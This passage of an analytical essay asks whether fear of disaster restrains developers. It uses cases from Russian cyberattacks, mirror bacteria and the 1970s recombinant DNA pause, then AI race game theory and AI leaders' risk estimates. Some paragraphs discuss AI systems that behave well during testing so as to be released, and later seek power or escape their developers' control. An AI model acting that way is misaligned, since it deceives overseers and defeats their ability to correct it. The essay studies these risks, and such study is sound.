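Sanctions and indictments are one possible reason for restraint. The United States first imposed sanctions in 2018, the European Union sanctioned the GRU unit in July 2020 (CERT-EU, 2020), and the American indictment followed that October. In 2024 American prosecutors charged more GRU officers over destructive attacks on Ukraine before the invasion, and the US Department of Justice's *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged* mentions a reward of up to $10 million for information. These measures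 are meant to penalize the individuals involved, but Chatham House notes that their effect is still difficult to measure. An officer who stays in Russia is unlikely to face an American court. The Russian government also went to war in 2022 despite the threat of much heavier sanctions, so it probably would not have restrained its hackers to avoid a few more.

Fear of retaliation is a more plausible explanation. In February 2022 Russia had a strong interest in keeping NATO out of the war, and NATO had said that a serious cyberattack could trigger its mutual defence clause. A worm that paralysed ports and hospitals in a dozen member states could have drawn NATO in. This fear did not stop Russia from disrupting communications in NATO countries with the Viasat attack, but the damage there was modest and mostly repairable.

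Better Western defences may also explain some of Russia's apparent restraint in 2022. After 2017, companies patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploited and separated their Ukrainian offices from the rest of their networks, as Cisco Talos had advised. Cisco Talos' *Ukraine campaign delivers defacement* repeated this advice before the invasion. Because of these changes, a worm like NotPetya would have spread less far in 2022.

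Military need is probably the main reason Russia used narrower weapons in 2022. An army that is about to attack wants to disable particular systems at a particular hour, and a worm does this badly. It can also destroy computers that the attacker's own spies are using. Russian leaders expected to take Kyiv within days, so they would have wanted many of Ukraine's networks kept working for the government they planned to install. In 2017 the GRU had no such plans for the computers it destroyed, and its whole aim may have been to spread disruption across the Ukrainian economy. Fear of blowback may have made narrower weapons more attractive in 2022, but an invading army had enough reason to prefer them anyway.

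## Mirror bacteria and recombinant DNA: researchers who stopped

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked the world never to build mirror bacteria, a hypothetical kind of microbe that some of them had hoped to create. Fifty years earlier, molecular biologists paused some of their experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Both groups stopped before anything went wrong, although they were free to carry on. These are probably the best cases on record for the claim that fear restrains developers.

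### Why mirror bacteria might escape natural defences

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. On its own, it would work just like the ordinary bacterium it was modelled on. A mirror bacterium could come only from a laboratory, because evolution would have to reverse every molecule at once to produce one.

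Immune cells recognise invaders through molecules that fit together, much as a right-hand glove fits only a right hand. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), the warning published in Science, argues that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might barely respond to mirror bacteria. In experiments, immune cells have trouble breaking down mirror proteins, and these proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system kills them. Mirror bacteria that entered this way might multiply instead, in a very wide range of species.

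Mirror bacteria would also have few natural enemies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the signatories, told Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" of this. Many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. They would find less to eat, since much natural food has the wrong handedness for them, but some nutrients have no handedness.

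In the worst case that Adamala and colleagues describe, mirror bacteria spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They write that they cannot rule this out, but they do not predict it. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems with them.

Some scientists once saw this separateness as a safety feature. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how the geneticist George Church and Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, imagined mirror life as a self-contained system that would leave other organisms alone. Church later signed the 2024 warning. That isolation would also let mirror bacteria escape the predators and immune systems that keep other bacteria in check.

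### How the researchers changed their minds

In 1992, when chemists reported the first mirror-image protein, two others, at Purdue University, briefly pointed out that normal life would have no defence against an escaped mirror organism. Hardly anyone followed this up, because such an organism seemed a remote prospect, and the fear had no effect until much later.

In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (MIT Technology Review), Ornes (2026) describes a February 2019 meeting at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists suggested projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, of the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalled that everybody thought the idea was cool, and that no immunologist was in the room. Kate Adamala, of the University of Minnesota, shared the first grant, which Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored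 Life* puts at $3 million. Chinese and German government funders also paid for work on mirror biology.

The push to examine the danger came from outside the field. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation studying catastrophic biological risks, began funding the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to look into biosecurity, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. A larger group, including Adamala and Szostak, then spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

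At first, Glass thought the danger couldn't be real. As Relman and a colleague took him through the arguments, he began to feel ill, because his two decades of work on synthetic cells might be leading to a catastrophe. Adamala told Ornes she was embarrassed that she had not raised the risk first.

### What the signatories gave up

The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to Think Global Health, where two of them explained the warning. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They also asked funders not to support research with that goal. They judged the technology to be at least a decade away, and the two authors in Think Global Health gave a range of 10 to 30 years. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues,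 2026), which RAND published in November 2026, gives the same range.

Most of the signatories had never planned to build a mirror organism, so they gave up little by signing. The evidence about restraint comes from the few who had planned to build one. Asimov Press names Adamala and Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah, as two who had hoped to create mirror life and turned against it. Both gave up the chance of a famous scientific first, and Adamala also gave up a line of research that had already won a large grant. As of January 2026, there was no known attempt to build a mirror organism.

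But they were giving up a distant goal, and could continue the work most likely to bring benefits soon. Adamala and colleagues proposed no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine, and wanted most research on synthetic cells to continue. They also argued that chemists could make mirror molecules in other ways, so mirror bacteria would add few benefits.

### Commitments and rules since the warning

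Nearly a hundred experts met in Paris in June 2025 and concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, according to the Institut Pasteur, which hosted them. More meetings followed that September, in Manchester and at the US National Academies. Participants in the American workshop were less certain. They noted that significant evidence about the threat was missing, and suggested that a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that makes a cell's proteins, might be the point at which to stop.

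UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror bacteria in 2025. In February 2026, Chinese and American policy research organisations jointly declared that no one should ever create them, and in March the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a brief on the risks.

Funders have some power over mirror-bacteria research because it would be very expensive. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have taken similar positions. The British research funding agency UKRI has taken the weaker step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

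The strongest government step so far is a policy the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July. It bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote includes creating mirror organisms in that category. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that implementation was due in mid-November.

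The policy's drafters acknowledge that stopping all such research would require a new law, so a company using its own money could still go ahead. As of September 2026, no government had banned the research by law, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy. Glass, who has said that pretty much everyone agrees mirror life is a bad idea, told Noema in *The Doomsday Organism* that he could imagine a drug company promising to build it safely and asking the public to trust it.

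Adamala and Glass changed their minds before any of these steps, so the steps can't explain the change. But the steps could help keep the next group of researchers from starting.

### Scientists who think the danger is overstated

The best-known critic is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China. In a comment for Nature, Zhu (2025) agrees that it should be uncontroversial to ban the creation of molecules or organisms that could endanger health or the environment. But he thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science. Nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary living cell from its parts, and his own laboratory has worked since 2016 on a simplified mirror ribosome without finishing it. He would wait until someone assembles an ordinary cell to consider further rules.

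Zhu also worries about losing useful research. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than natural ones and provoke a milder immune response. The Institut Pasteur mentions two drugs already on sale that consist largely of mirror amino acids. Zhu believes a mirror ribosome would greatly speed up the search for others. Adamala thinks that once somebody had a mirror ribosome, the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. If she is right, Zhu's checkpoint might come too late. Whether to build a mirror ribosome is a harder question than whether to build mirror bacteria, because restraint would mean giving up benefits in the near future, and the researchers have not agreed on an answer.

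Other critics question how harmful mirror bacteria would be. Ratmir Derda and colleagues pointed out that complex sugars on the surface of living cells are less uniform in their handedness than proteins or DNA, so the immune system might detect a whole mirror bacterium more easily than tests on single proteins suggest. Andy Ellington, of the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American for *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones. He later placed them at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity.

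Derda's point is specific, and experiments on mirror sugars could test it, so Esvelt is too dismissive when he says nobody has made a meaningful attempt to refute the warning. Researchers can also learn a good deal without building mirror bacteria. For example, they could study how ordinary bacteria cope in surroundings made of mirror molecules, which should show how mirror bacteria would cope in ordinary surroundings. Still, the critics have so far given reasons to think the chance of disaster is lower, but no evidence that it is negligible.

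Interest in building mirror life also persists. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, describes a speaker who presented estimates of mirror life's economic value and others who discussed the risks.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium common in the human gut. A colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed a much easier way to move genes between organisms. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers.

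Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The request had no legal force, but no one is known to have defied it.

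About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They postponed a few kinds of experiment, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules based on this approach for the research it funded. It began relaxing them in the late 1970s, as experience gave little sign of the feared harm. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace what remains of them.

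The general pause lasted about seven months and led to the second kind of restraint, building a version that can be confined. Adamala and colleagues rejected that solution for mirror bacteria in their 2024 warning. They argue that evolution or human error could defeat built-in weaknesses, and that once a safe version existed, somebody could fairly easily remove its safeguards. Glass said at the Paris conference that even the highest-security laboratories would be too risky.

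### What made stopping possible

With mirror bacteria, the developer's possible loss is unusually large relative to the gain. The gain, B, is small because there are other ways to make the useful molecules, while the developer's own loss, L, could be everything it has. If B is 10 and L is 100,000, the break-even chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, so a researcher could think the critics were mostly right and still decide to stop. The bacteria could eventually reach every continent, so distance would not protect the developer as it might have protected a Soviet commander using smallpox against America.

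Nobody was close to building a mirror bacterium, so Adamala did not have to worry that a rival would finish first and take the credit. The field was small enough for a few dozen people to discuss the problem privately and agree, and it depended on a few funders. But the least cautious member could break such an agreement, and this one is untested because no laboratory can build the organism yet.

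Stopping was harder in one respect for the biologists of 1974, because the rewards were near and several laboratories could already do the experiments. They stopped perhaps because the pause was short, covered only some of the work, and applied to competitors too. It may also have helped that few people had the necessary skills and most of them knew each other. A brief pause therefore doesn't require distant rewards or the absence of rivals. These conditions may matter much more for giving up a technology permanently, which the recombinant DNA researchers never intended to do.

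Both groups also announced their decisions, which is why anyone knows about them; other researchers may have dropped dangerous ideas without telling anybody.

### Self-protection or concern for others

If mirror bacteria could kill almost anyone, a selfish researcher and an altruistic one would both have reason to stop, so the decision alone doesn't reveal the motive. The researchers' statements point mainly to concern for others. Glass spoke of a catastrophe for the world, and Esvelt of "the entire future of humanity". People prefer to give unselfish reasons in public, but the timing supports those reasons. The danger was at least ten years away, and perhaps thirty, so some of the older signatories might not have lived to face it, while the credit for early progress would have come sooner.

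Self-protection probably played a larger part in the 1970s, since laboratory workers would have been the first to catch an escaped germ. Lawyers also told the biologists at Asilomar that they could be liable for accidents, and the historian Luis Campos told Ornes that the meeting began establishing guidelines only after that. Fear of a lawsuit is self-interested, but it is not fear of blowback, and it may have persuaded some scientists who doubted that the bacteria were dangerous.

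## Why a developer who fears disaster may still race

AI developers have close rivals, unlike the researchers who stopped trying to create mirror bacteria. The developers are in a race if each gains by finishing first and can save time by taking less care. Some prominent scientists nevertheless expect AI developers to avoid anything that might harm them.

### The claim that nobody would build dangerous AI

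At a press event in Paris in June 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the idea that AI could take over the world. He argued that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). LeCun told TIME that switching on an untested superintelligent system would be like putting a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without a test flight, which he called "stupid".

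The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took a similar view in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. One can always imagine a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer", he wrote, but the simple solution is "Don't build one." He found it absurd that people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI would give it control of the world without testing it. As evidence he pointed to the safety record of other technologies. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics.

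LeCun's statement applies only to a developer who realises that the system is unsafe. Pinker's evidence comes from technologies whose early failures killed some people and left others to learn from them, so it is less reassuring about a system whose first serious failure nobody can stop. Both men also thought the danger was remote, so they were partly arguing that p, the chance of disaster, is low. That is a different claim from saying that fear would restrain a developer who thought p was high.

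In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith accepts much of the claim that fear of blowback restrains developers. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, he writes, we would expect to see people not flying, rather than constant crashes. Household robots that killed people's cats would be hard to sell. Everyone involved in creating a doomsday virus would have a strong incentive to keep it from escaping. He therefore does not expect developers to deliberately release AI systems that are obviously misbehaving. He worries about systems that are useful and pass their tests but would later seek power in ways their developers did not intend.

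A developer could release an uncontrollable system by mistake. Tests cover only some of the situations a system will meet, and developers may not understand it well enough to predict its behaviour in the others. A capable system might also behave well during testing because that makes its release more likely. LeCun's comparison with jets fails here because a jet with a faulty wing cannot recognise a test flight and hide the fault.

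Carlsmith thinks other developers might knowingly release a dangerous system. They might expect to profit before anything went wrong, believe they could contain any misbehaviour, or want to stop a competitor from releasing one first. The risk to their own lives might not deter them, because people have knowingly risked death for power, glory, military victory and even scientific discovery. Each release might also add so little to the total danger that no developer saw its own decision as decisive.

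He illustrates the temptation by imagining a species of chimpanzee engineered to be cleverer than humans. Scientists keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food for solving problems. The chimps do not care about people and would seize power if they could. But if a pandemic broke out and the chimps could quickly design a vaccine, the scientists would face strong pressure to let them. Companies and armies that refused to use the chimps would fall behind those that did.

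Carlsmith does not think competition always leads to recklessness. Drug companies compete fiercely, but regulation, legal liability and the market seem to prevent a collapse in safety standards. Whether AI developers behave the same way depends on the penalties they face and on what they expect their rivals to do.

### Adding a rival to the calculation

The developer in the earlier example stood to gain 10 (B) from building, with a 0.1 chance of a disaster that would cost it 150 (L). It abstained because its expected loss of 15 was greater than the gain. Suppose it now has a rival, and let q be the chance that the rival builds the same system if the developer abstains. The rival's system is just as likely to cause a disaster and would do the developer just as much harm. Coming second costs the developer another 5, perhaps in lost sales or influence. Its two options are then worth:

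- building: 10 − 15 = −5
- abstaining: −q × (15 + 5) = −20q

The developer builds once q, the probability it assigns to its rival building, exceeds 5 ÷ 20, or 25 per cent. It fears disaster as much as before and still expects to lose by building, but it expects to lose more by waiting. For example, if it thinks the rival is 50 per cent likely to build, abstaining is worth −10, while building is worth −5.

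Slight overconfidence makes a large difference. If the developer puts the chance of disaster at 8 per cent for its own system and 10 per cent for its rival's, building is worth −2, and the developer builds once q exceeds 10 per cent.

In these figures, only the first system built can cause a disaster, so a developer that builds first also prevents the disaster its rival might have caused. That might be true of a system that could stop anyone else from building another, but the rival may well carry on after coming second. Suppose the rival builds with probability q whatever the developer does, and its system adds a separate 10 per cent chance of disaster. If the developer builds, the rival's system can ruin it only if its own system has not already done so, which adds an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.1 × 150 × q, or 13.5q. Building is now worth −5 − 13.5q, and the developer builds only if q exceeds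 about 77 per cent.

"If we don't build it, somebody else will" is a much weaker argument for racing when finishing first does not stop a rival from building its own system. The developer would avoid the disadvantage of coming second, but it would face nearly all of the risk from the rival's system in addition to the risk from its own.

### The unilateralist's curse

The chance that somebody else builds can be high even if every developer is careful. Suppose five developers independently assess a dangerous system, and each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as safe and building it. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one builds it is 41 per cent. With twenty developers, it would be 88 per cent.

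When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone, and that member is often the one who has made a mistake. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Carlsmith similarly argues that as more developers become able to build dangerous systems, it becomes more likely that at least one of them will be overconfident or unusually willing to take risks.

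The curse can also lead a developer who has judged the danger correctly to build. If it has four rivals like those in the example, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one of them builds by mistake. That is above the 25 per cent threshold, so the developer would build too, provided that only the first builder runs the risk.

The 41 per cent figure holds only if the developers make their mistakes independently. Developers who rely on the same tests will often make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where all five make the same mistake every time, the chance that anybody builds falls to 10 per cent, although all five would build if any did.

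Pooling their judgements would help more. If nobody built until at least three of the five had judged the system safe, the chance of a mistaken decision to build would be just under 1 per cent. The mirror-life researchers did something like this by comparing their views years before anyone could build the organism. But an optimist who is sure that the others are wrong may not accept being outvoted if being first is worth a great deal.

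### How rivals trade safety for speed

The calculation so far treats building as a yes-or-no decision, but a developer can also build sooner by taking fewer precautions, which makes it harder to build a version it can confine. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

In their model, each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

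A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures its hostility to the rival. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could gain by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ ÷ (e × n), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. Cutting safety slightly below this level would improve a team's chance of winning, but not by enough to make up for the added risk of disaster in a race it might have won anyway.

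The table applies their formulas to four cases. Each figure is the chance of a disaster.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safer when the teams are less hostile to each other. It is also safer when μ is larger, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions. In these examples, going from two teams to five makes the race more dangerous.

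The race is safest when the teams know least about their own and each other's capability. A team that learns it is weak takes risks because it can't win otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry about how close the second team is. If both are fully hostile and the leader is ahead by 0.2, it can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level down to 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose a higher level, the second team could overtake it by dropping all precautions.

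No team in this model considers any outcome worse than a disaster, but most of these races are still dangerous, partly because no team can leave the race or agree to slow down. As in the first calculation with a rival, only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states would deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. Hostility matters here too. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. The finding does not rule out a lagging state using the technology while still behind if the rivals are highly hostile.

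Developers face a different choice when they can watch each other and respond over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Neither firm cares about harm to anyone else.

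Both firms race if the danger is low enough. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can pace themselves instead. When they do, the leader goes only a limited distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other.

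Suppose two evenly matched firms would each increase their profits by 4 per cent a year if both raced, and by 2 per cent if both kept pace with safety research. If the risk of disaster stays constant once they outpace safety research, both would be better off keeping pace when that risk exceeds about 2 per cent a year. Each might still race if it expected the other to.

This is the best theoretical support for the claim that self-interest can restrain rivals, since neither firm has to care about the public. But it depends on both firms recognising the danger and noticing when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder if firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

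Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race in their model more dangerous, but the teams in it choose only once and cannot punish anybody for neglecting safety. AI developers follow each other's work for years, so openness probably helps them more than the model suggests. Openness would still be dangerous if two hostile rivals learned from it that they were nearly level and neither expected the other to slow down.

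*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a model that divides the pressure to race into three parts: developers value the present more than the future, they do not bear all the harm they risk, and they want to beat their rivals. It also cites a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting the same resources among more developers leads them to put more weight on speed.

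### An experiment with human players

Real people may not behave like the teams in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an online race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback rose the more often they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

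Players often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. This could be the better choice against an opponent who also played unsafe. In a race of average length, nine rounds, a safe player facing an opponent who never played safe would get about 5 units, while one who also never played safe could expect about 7. Against an opponent who always played safe, a player who did the same would get 59 units, while one who always chose unsafe development could expect only about 12.

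Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict how they played either. Looking for other patterns, the researchers found that players tended to answer an unsafe move with another. When a player had just chosen safe development and the race was level, the odds that their next move would be unsafe were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the opponent had just made an unsafe move. Players who had fallen behind also seemed more willing to take risks, though the evidence was weaker.

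The experiment is consistent with the idea that a rival's behaviour can outweigh fear of a loss, but does not prove it. The researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and every player had an opponent, so there was no group without competition for comparison. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a reckless AI developer could cause a disaster that also harmed its cautious rivals.

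AI models have since played the same game. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), they followed more extreme strategies than people did.

### What if the winner loses control too?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that there is little reason to race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, if it would destroy the winner. They are replying to Americans who want the United States to build it before China does. Supporters of such a race assume that the first country to build superintelligence could overpower every other country's military. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, but point out that an AI able to defeat the world's armies could also destroy the country that built it if that country lost control.

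L would then be the country's survival. They think p would be higher too, because a country could gain such a decisive lead only through extremely rapid progress, leaving little time to work out how to control the system. Rivalry would also draw money and people away from that work. They do not say how likely a loss of control is.

Katzke and Futerman add that a rival might attack American data centres before the project was finished, and that the few people in charge of a superintelligence could overthrow American democracy even if they kept the AI under control. The threat of a rival's attack would give the United States another reason not to race, although such an attack is not blowback.

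They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather build if the other builds. The figures from the calculation with a rival can show how this works. Suppose both countries have to decide at the same time, and if both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The results for one country are:

- Neither builds: 0.
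- It builds alone: 10 − 15 = −5.
- Both build: half of 10, minus half of 5, minus 15 = −12.5.
- Only its rival builds: −15 − 5 = −20.

A country does best by holding back if it is sure its rival will too, and it builds only if it thinks the rival is more than 40 per cent likely to build. The threshold was 25 per cent in the earlier calculation because the rival built only if the developer abstained. If L were 300 instead of 150, the country would build only if it thought the rival was more than 73 per cent likely to build. This supports Katzke and Futerman's argument that when a race is very dangerous, even imperfect trust may be enough to prevent it.

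Their illustration of a trust dilemma contains an error. Under the printed payoffs, a country does better by holding back whatever the other country does, so trust would be unnecessary. Two of the figures were probably swapped. If they are switched back, a country should hold back when it thinks the other is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same, although the payoffs are only illustrative.

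The argument fails if either country thinks the danger is small. If p is 0.05 in the example above, building alone is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, which is better than holding back. Building is also better if the rival builds. Both countries therefore build and get −5 each, when they could have had 0 by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and proof that the other side is keeping its promise would not solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its own. They would need penalties large enough to make building unattractive.

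The change happens when p is about 6.7 per cent, the same break-even point as for a developer without rivals. Trust alone works only if both governments believe that winning would be a bad bet for them and each knows that the other believes it.

A country might also fear its rival's victory as much as its own destruction. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. If the government considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, it will build. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the perceived chance of China building to below 10 per cent.

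Some people rank the outcomes differently. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, a leading physicist in the American atomic bomb project, on the possibility that the first test would burn up the atmosphere. "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis," he said, than to risk ending mankind. The project ran the test after its physicists calculated that the atmosphere would not burn.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. A leader might also offer its rival something in return for staying out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) describe such a pact in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer because both countries gain by keeping it.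 But when the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large.

Most agreements need a way to check that the other side is complying. Inspections can reveal too little to reassure the other side, or so much about a country's forces that it would rather have the arms race. Katzke and Futerman think this problem would defeat any attempt to control military AI in general, because armies and civilians use much the same systems. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. Governments could add outside auditors, protection for whistleblowers and monitoring built into the chips.

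The Biological Weapons Convention had no such checks, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to break it in secret. Large data centres are harder to hide than germ laboratories, but Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this could change if developers learn to spread the work over many sites or to train superintelligence with much less computing power.

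## AI companies and governments: stated fears and actual decisions

The heads of the leading AI companies do not share Yann LeCun's confidence that developers will decline to build an unsafe system. Some of them put the chance of catastrophe far above the 6.7 per cent at which the lone developer in the earlier example gave up, yet they are all still building. In 2026 the companies began to hold models back, and OpenAI paused some of its training. Most of these decisions limited who could use a finished model, but the danger that most worries the companies' leaders can arise earlier, while a company is still developing the model or using it for its own research.

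### What company leaders say about the danger

In February 2025 Elon Musk, who runs the company then called xAI, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he saw a 20 per cent chance of annihilation. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would not give a figure but called the risk "definitely non-zero". In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly".

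These numbers are hard to compare, because nobody explained how they reached their estimates and Amodei did not define "badly". A year later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) listed cyberattacks, bioterrorism, serious economic disruption and loss of control among the risks. A developer could contribute to the first three while keeping full control of its system.

OpenAI has not put a percentage on the risk, but in November 2025 it warned of "potentially catastrophic" risks from superintelligence and said that nobody should deploy such systems "without robust methods to align and control them" (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*). That condition covered only deployment, so a company could still have built the system first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since gone further. In an interview on 18 November, he said control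 could pass to AI by accident or by design (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). Twelve days later, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

They build anyway because they expect enormous benefits and see risks in holding back. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He also argues that not building would leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and say competition helps prevent a concentration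 of power.

Amodei (2026) also argues, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that careful developers can make the risk of disaster very small, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed probability of ruin. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example accepts a 25 per cent chance of disaster from its own system, is certain that its rival will build, and expects the rival's system to add a separate 25 per cent chance. With the same invented gains and losses, abstaining is worth −42.5 and building about −55.6, so the developer should abstain even though its rival will build. Building becomes the better choice only if the developer can cut its own risk or its rival's to about 13 per cent.

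Anthropic says it can lower both. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a safe practice is workable and others copy it. As evidence, he describes job candidates who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and told the companies they turned down why. Almost every time, he says, those companies then became more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that require little sacrifice. His account is weaker evidence that a rival would copy a practice that requires a large one, such as delaying its best model for a year.

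Amodei concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. In response, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even the best current practice falls far short of what superintelligence would require. If he is right, Anthropic's participation increases the risk that the company is trying to reduce.

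### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos

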